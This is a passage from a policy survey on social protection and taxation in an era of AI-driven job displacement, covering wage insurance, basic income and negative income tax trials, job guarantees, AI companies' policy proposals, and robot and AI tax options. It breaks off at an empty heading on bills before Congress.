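Several recent proposals would extend wage insurance to workers affected by AI. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would offer it to older workers who take lower-paid jobs because of AI, and Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends pilot schemes now because the outlook is uncertain. The economist Robert Litan has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s. In 2005 he, Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren estimated that a national scheme for long-serving workers, paying half the gap between their old and new wages for two years, would cost about $25 a year for each American worker. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which Litan published with the Brookings Institution in 2026, sets out a costed plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

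A rough calculation shows why supporters call such insurance cheap. Suppose half a million displaced workers a year take lower-paid jobs and qualify, and each receives $5,600, the average under TAA. The insurance would cost $2.8 billion a year, or $17.50 for each of about 160 million workers. If AI added another 1.5 million claimants a year, the cost would rise to $11.2 billion, or $70 per worker. Dropping the income limit would cost more, because people whose pay falls from $120,000 to $70,000 lose much more income.

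These figures leave out any savings on benefits and any extra tax revenue, both of which are harder to predict at that scale. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of Americans making new claims for unemployment benefit were eligible for TAA's wage insurance, so they could find work sooner without much effect on anyone else. If two million people a year had the same incentive, some would get jobs that others would have filled. Employers could not tell which applicants were eligible under TAA, but they would know about a national scheme and might offer lower pay, leaving the government to make up part of the difference.

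### Whether aid should depend on the cause

Many plans for AI follow Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in helping only people who lost their jobs for a particular reason. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. This would require someone to determine which workers had lost their jobs because of AI.

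Job losses to AI are harder to trace than job losses to imports, which leave customs records. Suppose an insurer lays off 40 of its 100 claims clerks in a year when it has bought an AI system, lost a large client and moved some work to the Philippines. The managers may not know how many of the 40 jobs the software replaced. Even if they do, they may overstate or hide AI's part.

Decisions on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions have depended heavily on the investigator's judgement. Investigators could demand confidential company records, yet some approved far more petitions than others in the same industry. Hyman's study relies on this variation, because similar workers got different decisions depending on who handled their case. He estimates that a worker whose case went to a strict investigator could lose $50,000 as a result.

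There are still arguments for tying aid to the cause of a job loss. When a government promotes a change that makes the country richer, it arguably owes something to the people it harms, and helping them may keep the change politically possible. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, American voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was stronger where the government had rejected more applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). People whose whole occupation is shrinking may also need more help than those who lost a job because their employer was badly run.

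Basing aid on why people lost their jobs can treat equally unlucky people very differently. A programmer who lost a $150,000 job to AI could receive more than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. This approach also requires the government to predict which workers will need help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, and that the profession has since become more popular than ever. A special subsidy for radiologists would have wasted money. The article concludes, "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", and proposes repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead.

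Equitable Growth takes a similar view but would keep some extra help for people who face unusual harm. It suggests that workers in certain high-risk occupations should qualify automatically when they lose their jobs, without anyone having to prove what caused the loss. This would be much faster than a petition, though the government would have to keep the list of occupations up to date.

Wage insurance hardly needs to establish why a worker lost her job, because the payment depends on how much her pay falls. A claims clerk who finds another job at her old salary gets nothing, whether or not she lost the first one to AI, while a clerk whose pay drops by a third gets a large payment. The government needs pay records and evidence that the worker did not resign, and state unemployment offices already collect most of this.

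### The case that adjustment programmes fail

Some critics think governments should stop trying to ease people out of disappearing jobs. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon, a fellow at the American think tank Hudson Institute, and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that earlier efforts did little for these workers and made the change more expensive for everyone else. They say a country gains from new technology by moving workers and capital quickly into better uses, and they fear that a larger safety net could leave millions of people idle.

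Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), as Congress ran it, gives critics of retraining plenty of support. It missed most of the workers it was meant for, and Mathematica found that its costs to society exceeded its benefits. Its rules also kept people out of work, because anyone who took a job lost the extended benefits. Trainees in Hyman's study did better than those in Mathematica's, but even his estimate does not rule out a return of zero. The trial of ordinary job centres found no gain from funding for training.

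The argument is much weaker when applied to every programme. Sectoral training has raised earnings in several randomised trials, which are about the best evidence economists can get. Wage insurance, which pays people only if they work, got them back to work sooner. TAA training made workers in depressed areas more likely to move and change industry, which is what Solon and Gramm want. They are also wrong to treat doing nothing as free. Workers at firms denied TAA went long spells without pay, and some ended up on disability benefits, which taxpayers also fund.

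A better objection is that the good results come from small programmes in an economy where other employers were hiring. Project QUEST could find nursing jobs for its graduates because San Antonio's hospitals needed nurses, and wage insurance can top up workers' pay only if they find new jobs. If AI reduced the number of jobs across most occupations at once, a course or a subsidy would mostly change who got the remaining jobs. Marinescu accepts this limit. Her plan relies on insurance and retraining if unemployment is brief, and moves towards a guaranteed income if it becomes widespread and lasting.

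## Basic income, public wealth funds and guaranteed jobs

If there were not enough jobs for everyone who wanted one, a government would have to either give people an income without work or create jobs itself. American reformers proposed both in the 1960s, when many people feared that computers would soon make most labour unnecessary.

### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin. The magazine Dissent, in *The Triple Revolution*, named the economist Robert Theobald as one of three people who prepared the memorandum. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating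 machines. The committee wrote mostly about cybernation, which it expected to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour.

The committee was more worried about incomes than about jobs. It argued that most people could buy things only because they had a job. As machines took over the work, people could no longer afford what the machines could make. Factories therefore stood partly idle, and more workers lost their jobs. Output per hour had been growing by more than 3.5 per cent a year, yet official unemployment remained at 5.5 per cent or more. The committee estimated that over 8 million Americans wanted work, twice the official count. It urged the government to give everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and poor relief, but it did not suggest an amount.

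For the transition, the committee proposed public works, cheap housing, 100,000 extra teachers a year and government licences to control the speed of automation. Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker, dissented from these proposals because they expected machines to fill most new ordinary jobs too. Susskind later made a similar objection, that growth creates new tasks but people will not necessarily be the ones to do them.

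Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. The New York Review of Books wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent before, but outside farming the rate had risen only to 2.5 per cent.

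The commission blamed high unemployment on weak spending. Between 1953 and 1960, output grew by 2.4 per cent a year, too slowly to employ a growing labour force whose productivity was also rising. Growth 0.4 percentage points faster would have kept unemployment from increasing. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commission wrote, meaning that plenty of useful work remained if somebody paid for it. It wanted the government to be the employer of last resort, starting with $2 billion for about 500,000 public service jobs. It also recommended a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax.

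Both documents supported public jobs and a guaranteed income. The committee expected the income to replace wages for more and more people. The commission, however, thought nearly everyone should and would keep earning a living, and wanted the income floor for those who could not earn enough.

The commission was right about the years that followed. According to Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent when the report came out, helped by tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War. About 160 million Americans now have jobs, compared with the 69 million jobs mentioned in the memorandum. But the commission looked only ten years ahead, so its success is little evidence about the effects of machines that can do most of what people do.

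### Who would receive what

The main proposals differ in whom they pay and what they ask in return.

| Proposal | Who is paid | What they receive | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Everyone | The same regular cash payment | None |
| Negative income tax | People with low incomes | Cash that shrinks as their income rises | Reporting their income |
| Public wealth fund | Every citizen or resident | A share of the returns on investments the government owns | Usually a period of residence |
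| Job guarantee | Anyone who asks for work | A wage | Doing the job |

A government can pay out the returns from a public wealth fund as dividends or spend them on services. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* distinguishes such a fund from universal basic capital, under which the government gives people their own assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and may restrict their right to sell them.

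A basic income looks far more expensive than a negative income tax because it also goes to the rich, but the two can leave every household with the same after-tax income. Suppose a basic income pays each household $12,000 a year and the government taxes all earnings at 40 per cent. A negative income tax could instead guarantee $12,000 and withdraw 40 cents for each dollar earned, so that the payment reaches zero when earnings reach $30,000. Households would pay 40 per cent tax on anything they earned above that.

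| Earnings | Basic income, then tax | Negative income tax | Net income under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$12,000, −$0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | +$12,000, −$4,000 | +$8,000 | $18,000 |
| $30,000 | +$12,000, −$12,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | +$12,000, −$24,000 | −$12,000 | $48,000 |

For these four households, the basic income pays out $48,000 and collects $40,000, while the negative income tax pays out $20,000 and collects $12,000. Both have a net cost of $8,000. The incentive to work is also the same, because a household keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar it earns under either plan.

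In practice, a basic income and a negative income tax differ mainly in timing. When a clerk loses her job, her basic income continues and her tax stops. Under a negative income tax, she has to report the loss and wait for the office to recalculate her payment. However, a basic income requires a higher tax rate on ordinary earnings from the start, which voters are less likely to accept even if most of the money comes back to them.

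### What people did with the money

The American government tested negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982 on more than 8,000 low-income families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Gary in Indiana, and Seattle and Denver. Researchers randomly assigned families to plans with different guarantees and withdrawal rates, or to a control group. Philip Robins compared the results in 1985 and found that, on average, husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Some of this reduction was only in reported work, because families receiving payments had a reason to under-report their earnings.

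The money had some other benefits, such as more teenagers finishing school in New Jersey, but it did not leave families better off in the long run. David Price and Jae Song traced the Seattle and Denver participants four decades later in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018). After the experiment, adults who had received payments earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, mostly because they earned less in their fifties. Their children did neither better nor worse than other children.

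Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly all its residents, children included, since 1982. The money comes from the investment returns of a state fund built on oil and gas royalties (Chao, 2026, *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*). The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trends before 1982. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Probably some people chose to work less, while the extra spending created jobs in shops and services. Brett Watson and colleagues found that police in Anchorage recorded 10 per cent more incidents involving drink or drugs in the four weeks after payment, but 8 per cent fewer property crimes.

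Finland tested whether people would take more jobs if they could keep their benefit. In 2017 and 2018, the government gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about what they already received after tax, and let them keep it if they found work, which made taking a job pay much better. In the first year they worked no more than a control group of other unemployed people. In the second they worked about six days more, but by then the government had tightened the benefit rules for the control group, which makes the comparison unreliable. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for the control group. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group responded, so the difference may partly reflect who replied.

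The largest recent American trial paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to start and fund, ran the trial. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in households with an average income of about $30,000, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by roughly 40 per cent.

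*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and her co-authors, found that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,500 a year lower. Each dollar of payment reduced the household's other income by at least 21 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and they did not find better jobs, although some supporters had expected them to use the money to search for longer. A companion study found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

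These results contradict both the fear that recipients will stop working and the hope that cash will transform their careers. A fall in working time of an hour or two a week is a cost to taxpayers when employers need workers. It would matter less in an economy with too few jobs, where other people would want the hours that recipients gave up.

### What the trials leave open

OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients were too few to change rents in Texas or wages in Illinois. If everyone received $1,000 a month, landlords in cities with little spare housing could take some of it by raising rents. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work because people could afford to refuse it, or they might offer less because workers could live on lower wages. A randomised trial can detect such effects only if it pays whole communities. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied such a trial in Kenya, where a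 charity gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. The money amounted to over 15 per cent of local output, but average prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. That is encouraging for places with idle workers and land, but it is weak evidence about rents in Boston. The money also came from abroad, so nobody in those villages paid the taxes that a national scheme would need.

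A temporary payment may also affect people differently from a permanent one. Few 35-year-olds will give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month. But some may take time off while the payments last, whereas with a permanent payment they would have no reason to hurry. In Seattle and Denver, families whose payments lasted five years reduced their work more than those with three-year payments, so short trials probably understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work. Alaska's dividend is permanent but much too small to live on.

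None of the trials took place in an economy where employers no longer needed most workers. OpenResearch's ran mainly while American employers struggled to fill vacancies, so it measured how many people would turn down available work. None of the trials focused on experienced workers whose occupation had disappeared. A 52-year-old claims manager who loses a $90,000 salary is in a very different position from a 28-year-old for whom $1,000 a month is a large increase in income.

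### Guaranteed jobs in Austria and India

Marienthal, a former mill settlement in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, is famous among unemployment researchers. Its textile factory closed around 1930, and Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the effects on its residents. Despite having more free time, people borrowed only about half as many library books as before. They also walked more slowly, lost track of their days and dropped out of clubs.

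In October 2020 the region's employment service began offering a job to every resident of the town who had been out of work for at least a year. Participation was voluntary and started with about eight weeks of preparation. Participants then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise that did work such as gardening, carpentry and renovation, at wages set by collective agreement.

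Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022). They matched 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start about four months before the other. In February 2021, those who had started had more income and security than those still waiting. They also had a more structured day, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them, but their physical health was no better. The scheme also lowered the town's overall unemployment relative to similar towns. However, the trial was small, and because participants gained both money and work, it is unclear which of the two improved their lives.

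India's programme was far larger. A 2005 law gave every rural household the right to 100 days of manual work a year, such as digging ponds and building roads, at a set minimum wage, but officials often turned people away. Puja Dutta and colleagues found that 45 per cent of rural households wanted this work in 2009–2010, and more than two in five of those got none.

The programme covered whole districts, so it provides evidence about wages that cash trials lack. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform in Andhra Pradesh that made payments quicker and harder to steal. Officials introduced it in random order across large areas. Where the programme worked better, the earnings of households registered for it rose by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the increase came from private employers. Workers who could count on public work demanded higher pay elsewhere. Private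 employment also rose, perhaps because a few landowners had been holding wages down and because better-paid workers spent more locally. The effects may differ in rich countries, particularly where employers already compete hard for staff.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law with one that promises 125 days of work but lets states suspend it for up to 60 days in busy farming seasons. The suspension is meant to help farmers who complained they could not find labourers at harvest time.

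### An American guarantee at $25 an hour

Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee on 17 September 2026. Her office's announcement, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), describes an enforceable legal right to a job for every adult who wants one, in work such as child care, transport and environmental protection. The federal government would pay and local bodies would run the projects. Wages would be at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The guarantee would not replace unemployment insurance, according to a summary of an earlier version, *Federal Job Guarantee Resolution*.

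Full-time work at $25 an hour pays about $52,000 a year. Common Dreams' *Progressives Introduce $25 Minimum Wage* (2026) cites campaigners who say a single adult needs that much in most of the country. The federal minimum wage is $7.25. The median American wage was just under $24 an hour in 2024, so tens of millions of people with jobs could earn more by switching to the programme. Private employers would have to raise pay or lose staff, which Pressley's office presents as an advantage, but a care home might raise its fees or close. The 1966 commission had a more modest design, with pay no lower than the minimum wage for most people, so that workers would want to move on to better jobs.

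The resolution would not create any jobs even if the House passed it. Its first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 145* (2021), only recognised a federal duty to create a guarantee. A separate bill would set up trial guarantees in up to 15 areas of high unemployment, according to *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*, a statement from Senator Cory Booker's office. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced the House bill, the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, in February. The scheme for 62 Austrians was too small to show how many people would leave private employers for guaranteed jobs, but trials on this scale could.

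### What AI companies propose

The companies that build AI have recently joined this debate, and they have a financial interest in it. They sell the products that may displace workers, and voters who expect a share of the companies' profits may be less inclined to restrict them.

The policy ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, include a public wealth fund and safety-net programmes that respond quickly to job losses (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would pay all citizens directly, whatever their wealth (*OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence*). Salvaggio's *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) points out that the paper appeared while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and preparing to sell shares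 to the public. In August, OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations to test and challenge its ideas (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gives priority to expanding unemployment benefits if job losses are large but temporary. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would consider a basic income, wealth funds or ways of sharing company equity, but it says it is less certain about these. Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google's AI laboratory, evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. They judge each policy by its effects on welfare and on people's control over their lives, its feasibility, and how well it would hold up in different futures.

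A proposal can be sound even if a company has an interest in it. A wealth fund has an advantage over a fixed payment because its returns should rise if AI shifts income from wages to profits. But who gains depends on the terms. If a government buys $100 billion of AI shares at the market price, existing shareholders give up nothing, and the public bears the loss if the shares fall. If the companies must hand over the shares, existing shareholders bear the cost. Either way, the government would own part of an industry it regulates, and stricter rules could reduce every citizen's dividend.

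### Whether people need income or work

Gene Sperling, who has advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues in *On AI* (2026) that the basic mistake in all universal payments is to underrate the dignity, purpose and company that people get from work. He also thinks the payments would use up money that could create jobs, and that workers have little power to demand higher pay unless jobs are plentiful. He prefers to pay people to do useful work that is now neglected, particularly care. As a precedent, he cites President Franklin Roosevelt's Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men in the 1930s even though sending them cheques would have been cheaper.

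The best evidence for Sperling's view of work is an experiment in which Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly gave Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh either paid work or the same money for doing almost nothing. Work improved their mental wellbeing considerably more than cash alone did, and two thirds of the workers said they would work another week without pay. The refugees were confined to a camp with very little else to do, so the effect may be weaker among people with friends nearby and other ways to spend their time.

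Much of the harm of unemployment may come from failing to do what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, but they became markedly more satisfied once they could call themselves pensioners. If failing to meet expectations is the main reason unemployment hurts, a basic income might make joblessness more bearable by making it respectable, though a government cannot guarantee that respect by passing a law.

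People may also need less work than they now do. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that British people who moved from unemployment into a job had better mental health even if they worked only about a day a week, and that longer hours brought no further gain. People who find jobs may differ from those who don't, but the result fits Keynes's guess that a few hours of work would be enough to keep people content. Korinek, whose model with Suh predicts that wages could collapse, treats distributing "meaning & agency" as a separate concern from distributing income. A government could address both by giving everyone a cash income and offering part-time public jobs to those who want them.

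A payment that helps someone with a job can be far too small to replace a lost wage. A basic income of $1,000 a month would give a secretary who lost a $48,000-a-year job a quarter of her old pay, and would give the same amount to a neighbour who was still working. Alaska's $1,000 dividend in 2025 was worth about two weeks of average unemployment benefit. A US fund of $1 trillion that paid out 4 per cent a year would give each resident about $120 a year. A full-time guaranteed job at $25 an hour would more than replace the secretary's salary, provided she could do the work on offer.

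Supporters of universal payments reply that targeted aid misses many of the people it is meant for, as TAA did, and that graduates who have never been hired can't show they lost a job. They have a good point about coverage, but universality is expensive when few people are displaced. With $300 billion a year, the government could pay about $1,100 to each of roughly 270 million adults, or $30,000 to each of 10 million displaced workers. If 100 million people lost their livelihoods, the same money would give each of them only $3,000, and limiting payments to them would save much less. Targeted help therefore makes more sense at the levels of displacement seen so far, and the case for paying everyone becomes stronger as more people lose work.

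## Paying for social protection when less income comes from wages

Governments pay for much of their social protection by taxing wages. A displaced worker who claims benefits also stops paying those taxes, so costs rise as revenue falls. The same happens in recessions, but a government can borrow until they end. It can't borrow indefinitely if the lost wages never return.

### How much tax comes from labour

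About three quarters of US federal revenue came from labour in 2023, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes brought in 36 per cent of the total and individual income tax another 49 per cent, about four fifths of it from wages and retirement income. In the United Kingdom, taxes linked to employment bring in a little over 42 per cent of receipts. The British share is lower partly because the country also has value added tax (VAT), a consumption tax with no US federal equivalent.

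A smaller labour share of income need not reduce tax revenue if the economy grows faster. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, by 2030. The gain would be smaller if more of the new income went to capital, which the United States taxes more lightly than labour. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, which simulates displacement directly, finds that higher corporate profits from AI would not make up for lost taxes on labour unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects the premise of a falling labour share and advises governments not to redesign the tax system around it.

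### What happens to the tax on one job

Suppose an American company replaces a worker who earned $80,000 with an AI service that costs $30,000 a year. With the employer's payroll taxes, she cost the company $86,162, so it saves $56,162. The table below rests on these assumptions:

- She is single, has no other income, takes the standard deduction at 2026 federal rates and does not find another job.
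- Her state has no income tax. The calculation leaves out state unemployment tax, health insurance and pension contributions.
- The AI provider spends $20,000 of its fee on computing and other costs and keeps $10,000 as profit. The table ignores any tax its suppliers pay.
- Both companies pay the full 21 per cent corporate tax, and shareholders receive the rest as dividends or capital gains. A quarter of this goes to people who pay 20 per cent tax on it, and the rest to pension funds and others who pay none.
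- People spend everything they receive, and a 6 per cent state sales tax applies to two fifths of their spending.

| Tax | Before | Company keeps the saving as profit | Company passes the saving to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | $12,282 | $0 | $0 |
| Income tax on wages | $8,770 | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax, employer | $0 | $11,794 | $0 |
| Corporate tax, AI provider | $0 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
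| Tax on dividends and capital gains | $0 | $2,613 | $395 |
| Sales tax | $1,563 | $1,192 | $1,528 |
| Total | $22,615 | $17,699 | $4,023 |

Governments lose about a fifth of the revenue if the company keeps the saving, and more than four fifths if competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. RAND similarly finds that tax receipts could fall further if AI is widely available at cost.

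The result also depends heavily on whether the worker finds another job and what it pays. If she finds one at $60,000, she and her new employer pay about $15,450 in tax, including sales tax on what she spends. Total revenue is higher than before if her old company kept the saving, and about $3,100 lower if it cut its prices. A serious fiscal problem therefore arises only if workers stay jobless or take much deeper pay cuts.

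Even if total revenue did not fall, it would go to different parts of the budget. All but $42 of the payroll tax in the table pays for Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. Corporate tax goes into the general budget, and Congress would have to vote to move money from there to those programmes.

### The argument against taxing machines

In 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed that a robot that takes someone's job should be taxed as the worker was. Most economists dislike the idea because of the production efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. The theorem implies that a government should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, even if all its other taxes do some harm.

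Suppose a task costs $50,000 with a robot and $55,000 by hand. A 20 per cent robot tax raises the cost with a robot to $60,000, so the firm uses people. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the task costs $5,000 more than necessary. The country would have done better if the firm had used the robot and the government had taxed what people earn or buy.

The theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of labour at its own rate. Tax offices know what people earn, but they can't easily tell a machine operator working full time for $40,000 from an engineer earning the same in two days a week. Most recent arguments for a robot tax start from this limitation.

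### When a robot tax could help

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models a government that wants to help routine workers, whose tasks robots can do. If the government gives generous support to everyone earning $40,000, some engineers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax keeps routine wages closer to engineers' wages, so engineers have less reason to cut their hours and the government can support routine workers more generously.

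In the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot retrain later. Permanent protection for older routine workers would encourage young people to enter a declining occupation. The best tax therefore falls from 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018 to 2.2 per cent in the next and 0.6 per cent in the one after that, then to zero once the older workers have retired. Later governments would find it difficult to keep to this plan, because each could help the routine workers of its own day by extending the tax.

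Rebelo and his co-authors disagree with Gates about revenue. In their model, automation raises total tax receipts because output grows. But the robots in that model make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive. AI that replaced those workers too could leave a revenue gap like the one in the table. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites research in which taxing AI, rather than ordinary capital, may become worthwhile once cognitive workers are at a disadvantage to manual workers.

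Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make few assumptions about how robots work. They calculate the best robot tax from measured changes in pay across the wage distribution, using Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States. The published range is 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*), down from 3.8 to 6.4 per cent in their April 2022 draft. They also find that the best tax may shrink as automation advances, because each extra robot then widens pay gaps by less.

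Costinot and Werning's formula depends only on relative pay, so a technology that cut everyone's wages by the same percentage would justify no tax, however much hardship it caused. A robot tax would also raise very little. In their draft, Americans' total earnings from work are 245 times the country's spending on robots, so a 3.7 per cent tax would bring in about 15 cents for every $1,000 of wages.

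### A tax code that favours machines

American tax law already encourages firms to automate, which is another argument for taxing automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that taxes take 25.5 to 33.5 per cent of the return to labour. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. If taxes take a quarter of the cost of labour, someone willing to do a job for $75 costs the employer $100. The employer would then save money by using a machine that costs $90, even though little of that $90 is tax and the machine uses more resources than the worker's time is worth.

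Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4 per cent. If Congress won't change the current rates, they recommend a tax of about 10 per cent on automation, which would raise employment by 1.1 per cent. The tax would mainly prevent so-so automation, because firms would still automate a task if doing so cut its cost by more than the tax. To collect it, officials would have to distinguish machines that replace people from machines that help them, which is difficult with welding robots and more difficult with chatbots.

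These numbers depend heavily on how strongly investors respond to tax. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, points out that the study assumes an elasticity of only 0.67, while another study estimated 6 to 14. If the higher figures are right, taxing capital at 27 per cent would greatly reduce investment. Zwick's objection casts more doubt on the exact rates than on the finding that labour is taxed more heavily than machines. Cutting payroll taxes would narrow that gap without a robot tax, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

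### The options now under discussion

Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water to a tax on driverless taxis. Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the main kinds of AI tax without recommending one. The table draws largely on their analysis.

| Option | What it taxes | How companies can avoid it | Whether it slows useful adoption |
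|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Payments for AI services, or the amount of text processed | Running their own models | Yes, since it raises the cost of helpful and harmful uses alike |
| Computing | Chips, server time or data-centre electricity | Moving data centres abroad, or owning them if only rented time is taxable | Yes, including research and training |
| Excess profits | Profit above a normal return | Booking profits in low-tax countries or under other activities | Very little, if the tax also allows for losses |
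| Consumption | What households buy | Buying from untaxed sellers | Very little, if businesses are exempt |
| Public ownership | Part of a company's shares | Moving the company or starting a new one | Possibly, if investors fear a repeat |

Many proposals for taxing AI use would charge by the token, the small piece of text (often part of a word) that language models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such a tax would be easy to audit and carry little risk for innovation. But a fixed charge per token would soon become too high relative to the price of tokens, which *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate as having fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 on a million tokens that sell for $10 is 10 per cent, but if the price fell to 5 cents, the same tax would be 2,000 per cent. The paper looks more favourably on a levy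 of around 3 per cent on the revenue from AI models, which would raise $900 in the example of the $80,000 job.

Economists disagree about whether to tax businesses' use of AI. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers, since a tax on business use also raises the cost of everything made with AI. But the $30,000 service in the example would then go untaxed. Faivre and Cen consider taxing companies' use because it displaces workers, though they note that the tax would also discourage AI that helps people do their jobs. The better choice depends on whether the government wants to slow displacement or only to pay for its consequences.

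Korinek, who has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, and Lockwood firmly oppose taxing computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Governments have other reasons to tax data centres, such as the strain they put on local electricity supplies. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Electricity is easy to meter, but metering doesn't show how much of it goes to AI rather than other uses such as film streaming.

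In theory, excess profits are the most attractive thing to tax. If investors need a 10 per cent return to build a data centre and earn 40 per cent, a tax on the extra 30 points, which economists call a rent, would not have changed their decision to build. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that high profits may partly be a reward for risk. A company that succeeds where nine others failed looks very profitable, but investors might not have backed any of the ten if they had expected the government to tax the winner heavily and do nothing for the losers.

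Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to raise most of the revenue if labour's share of income falls far. People pay these taxes whether they live on wages, dividends or old savings. In the example of the $80,000 job, sales tax falls by less than a quarter in either case, while the taxes on wages disappear. Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend nearly all they have, so the government would need to return much of the money as benefits. If AI systems eventually ran companies and reinvested almost everything they earned, a consumption tax would leave most of the economy untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital of those systems directly, at about 4 per cent a year in a simple version of their model.

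### Bills before Congress

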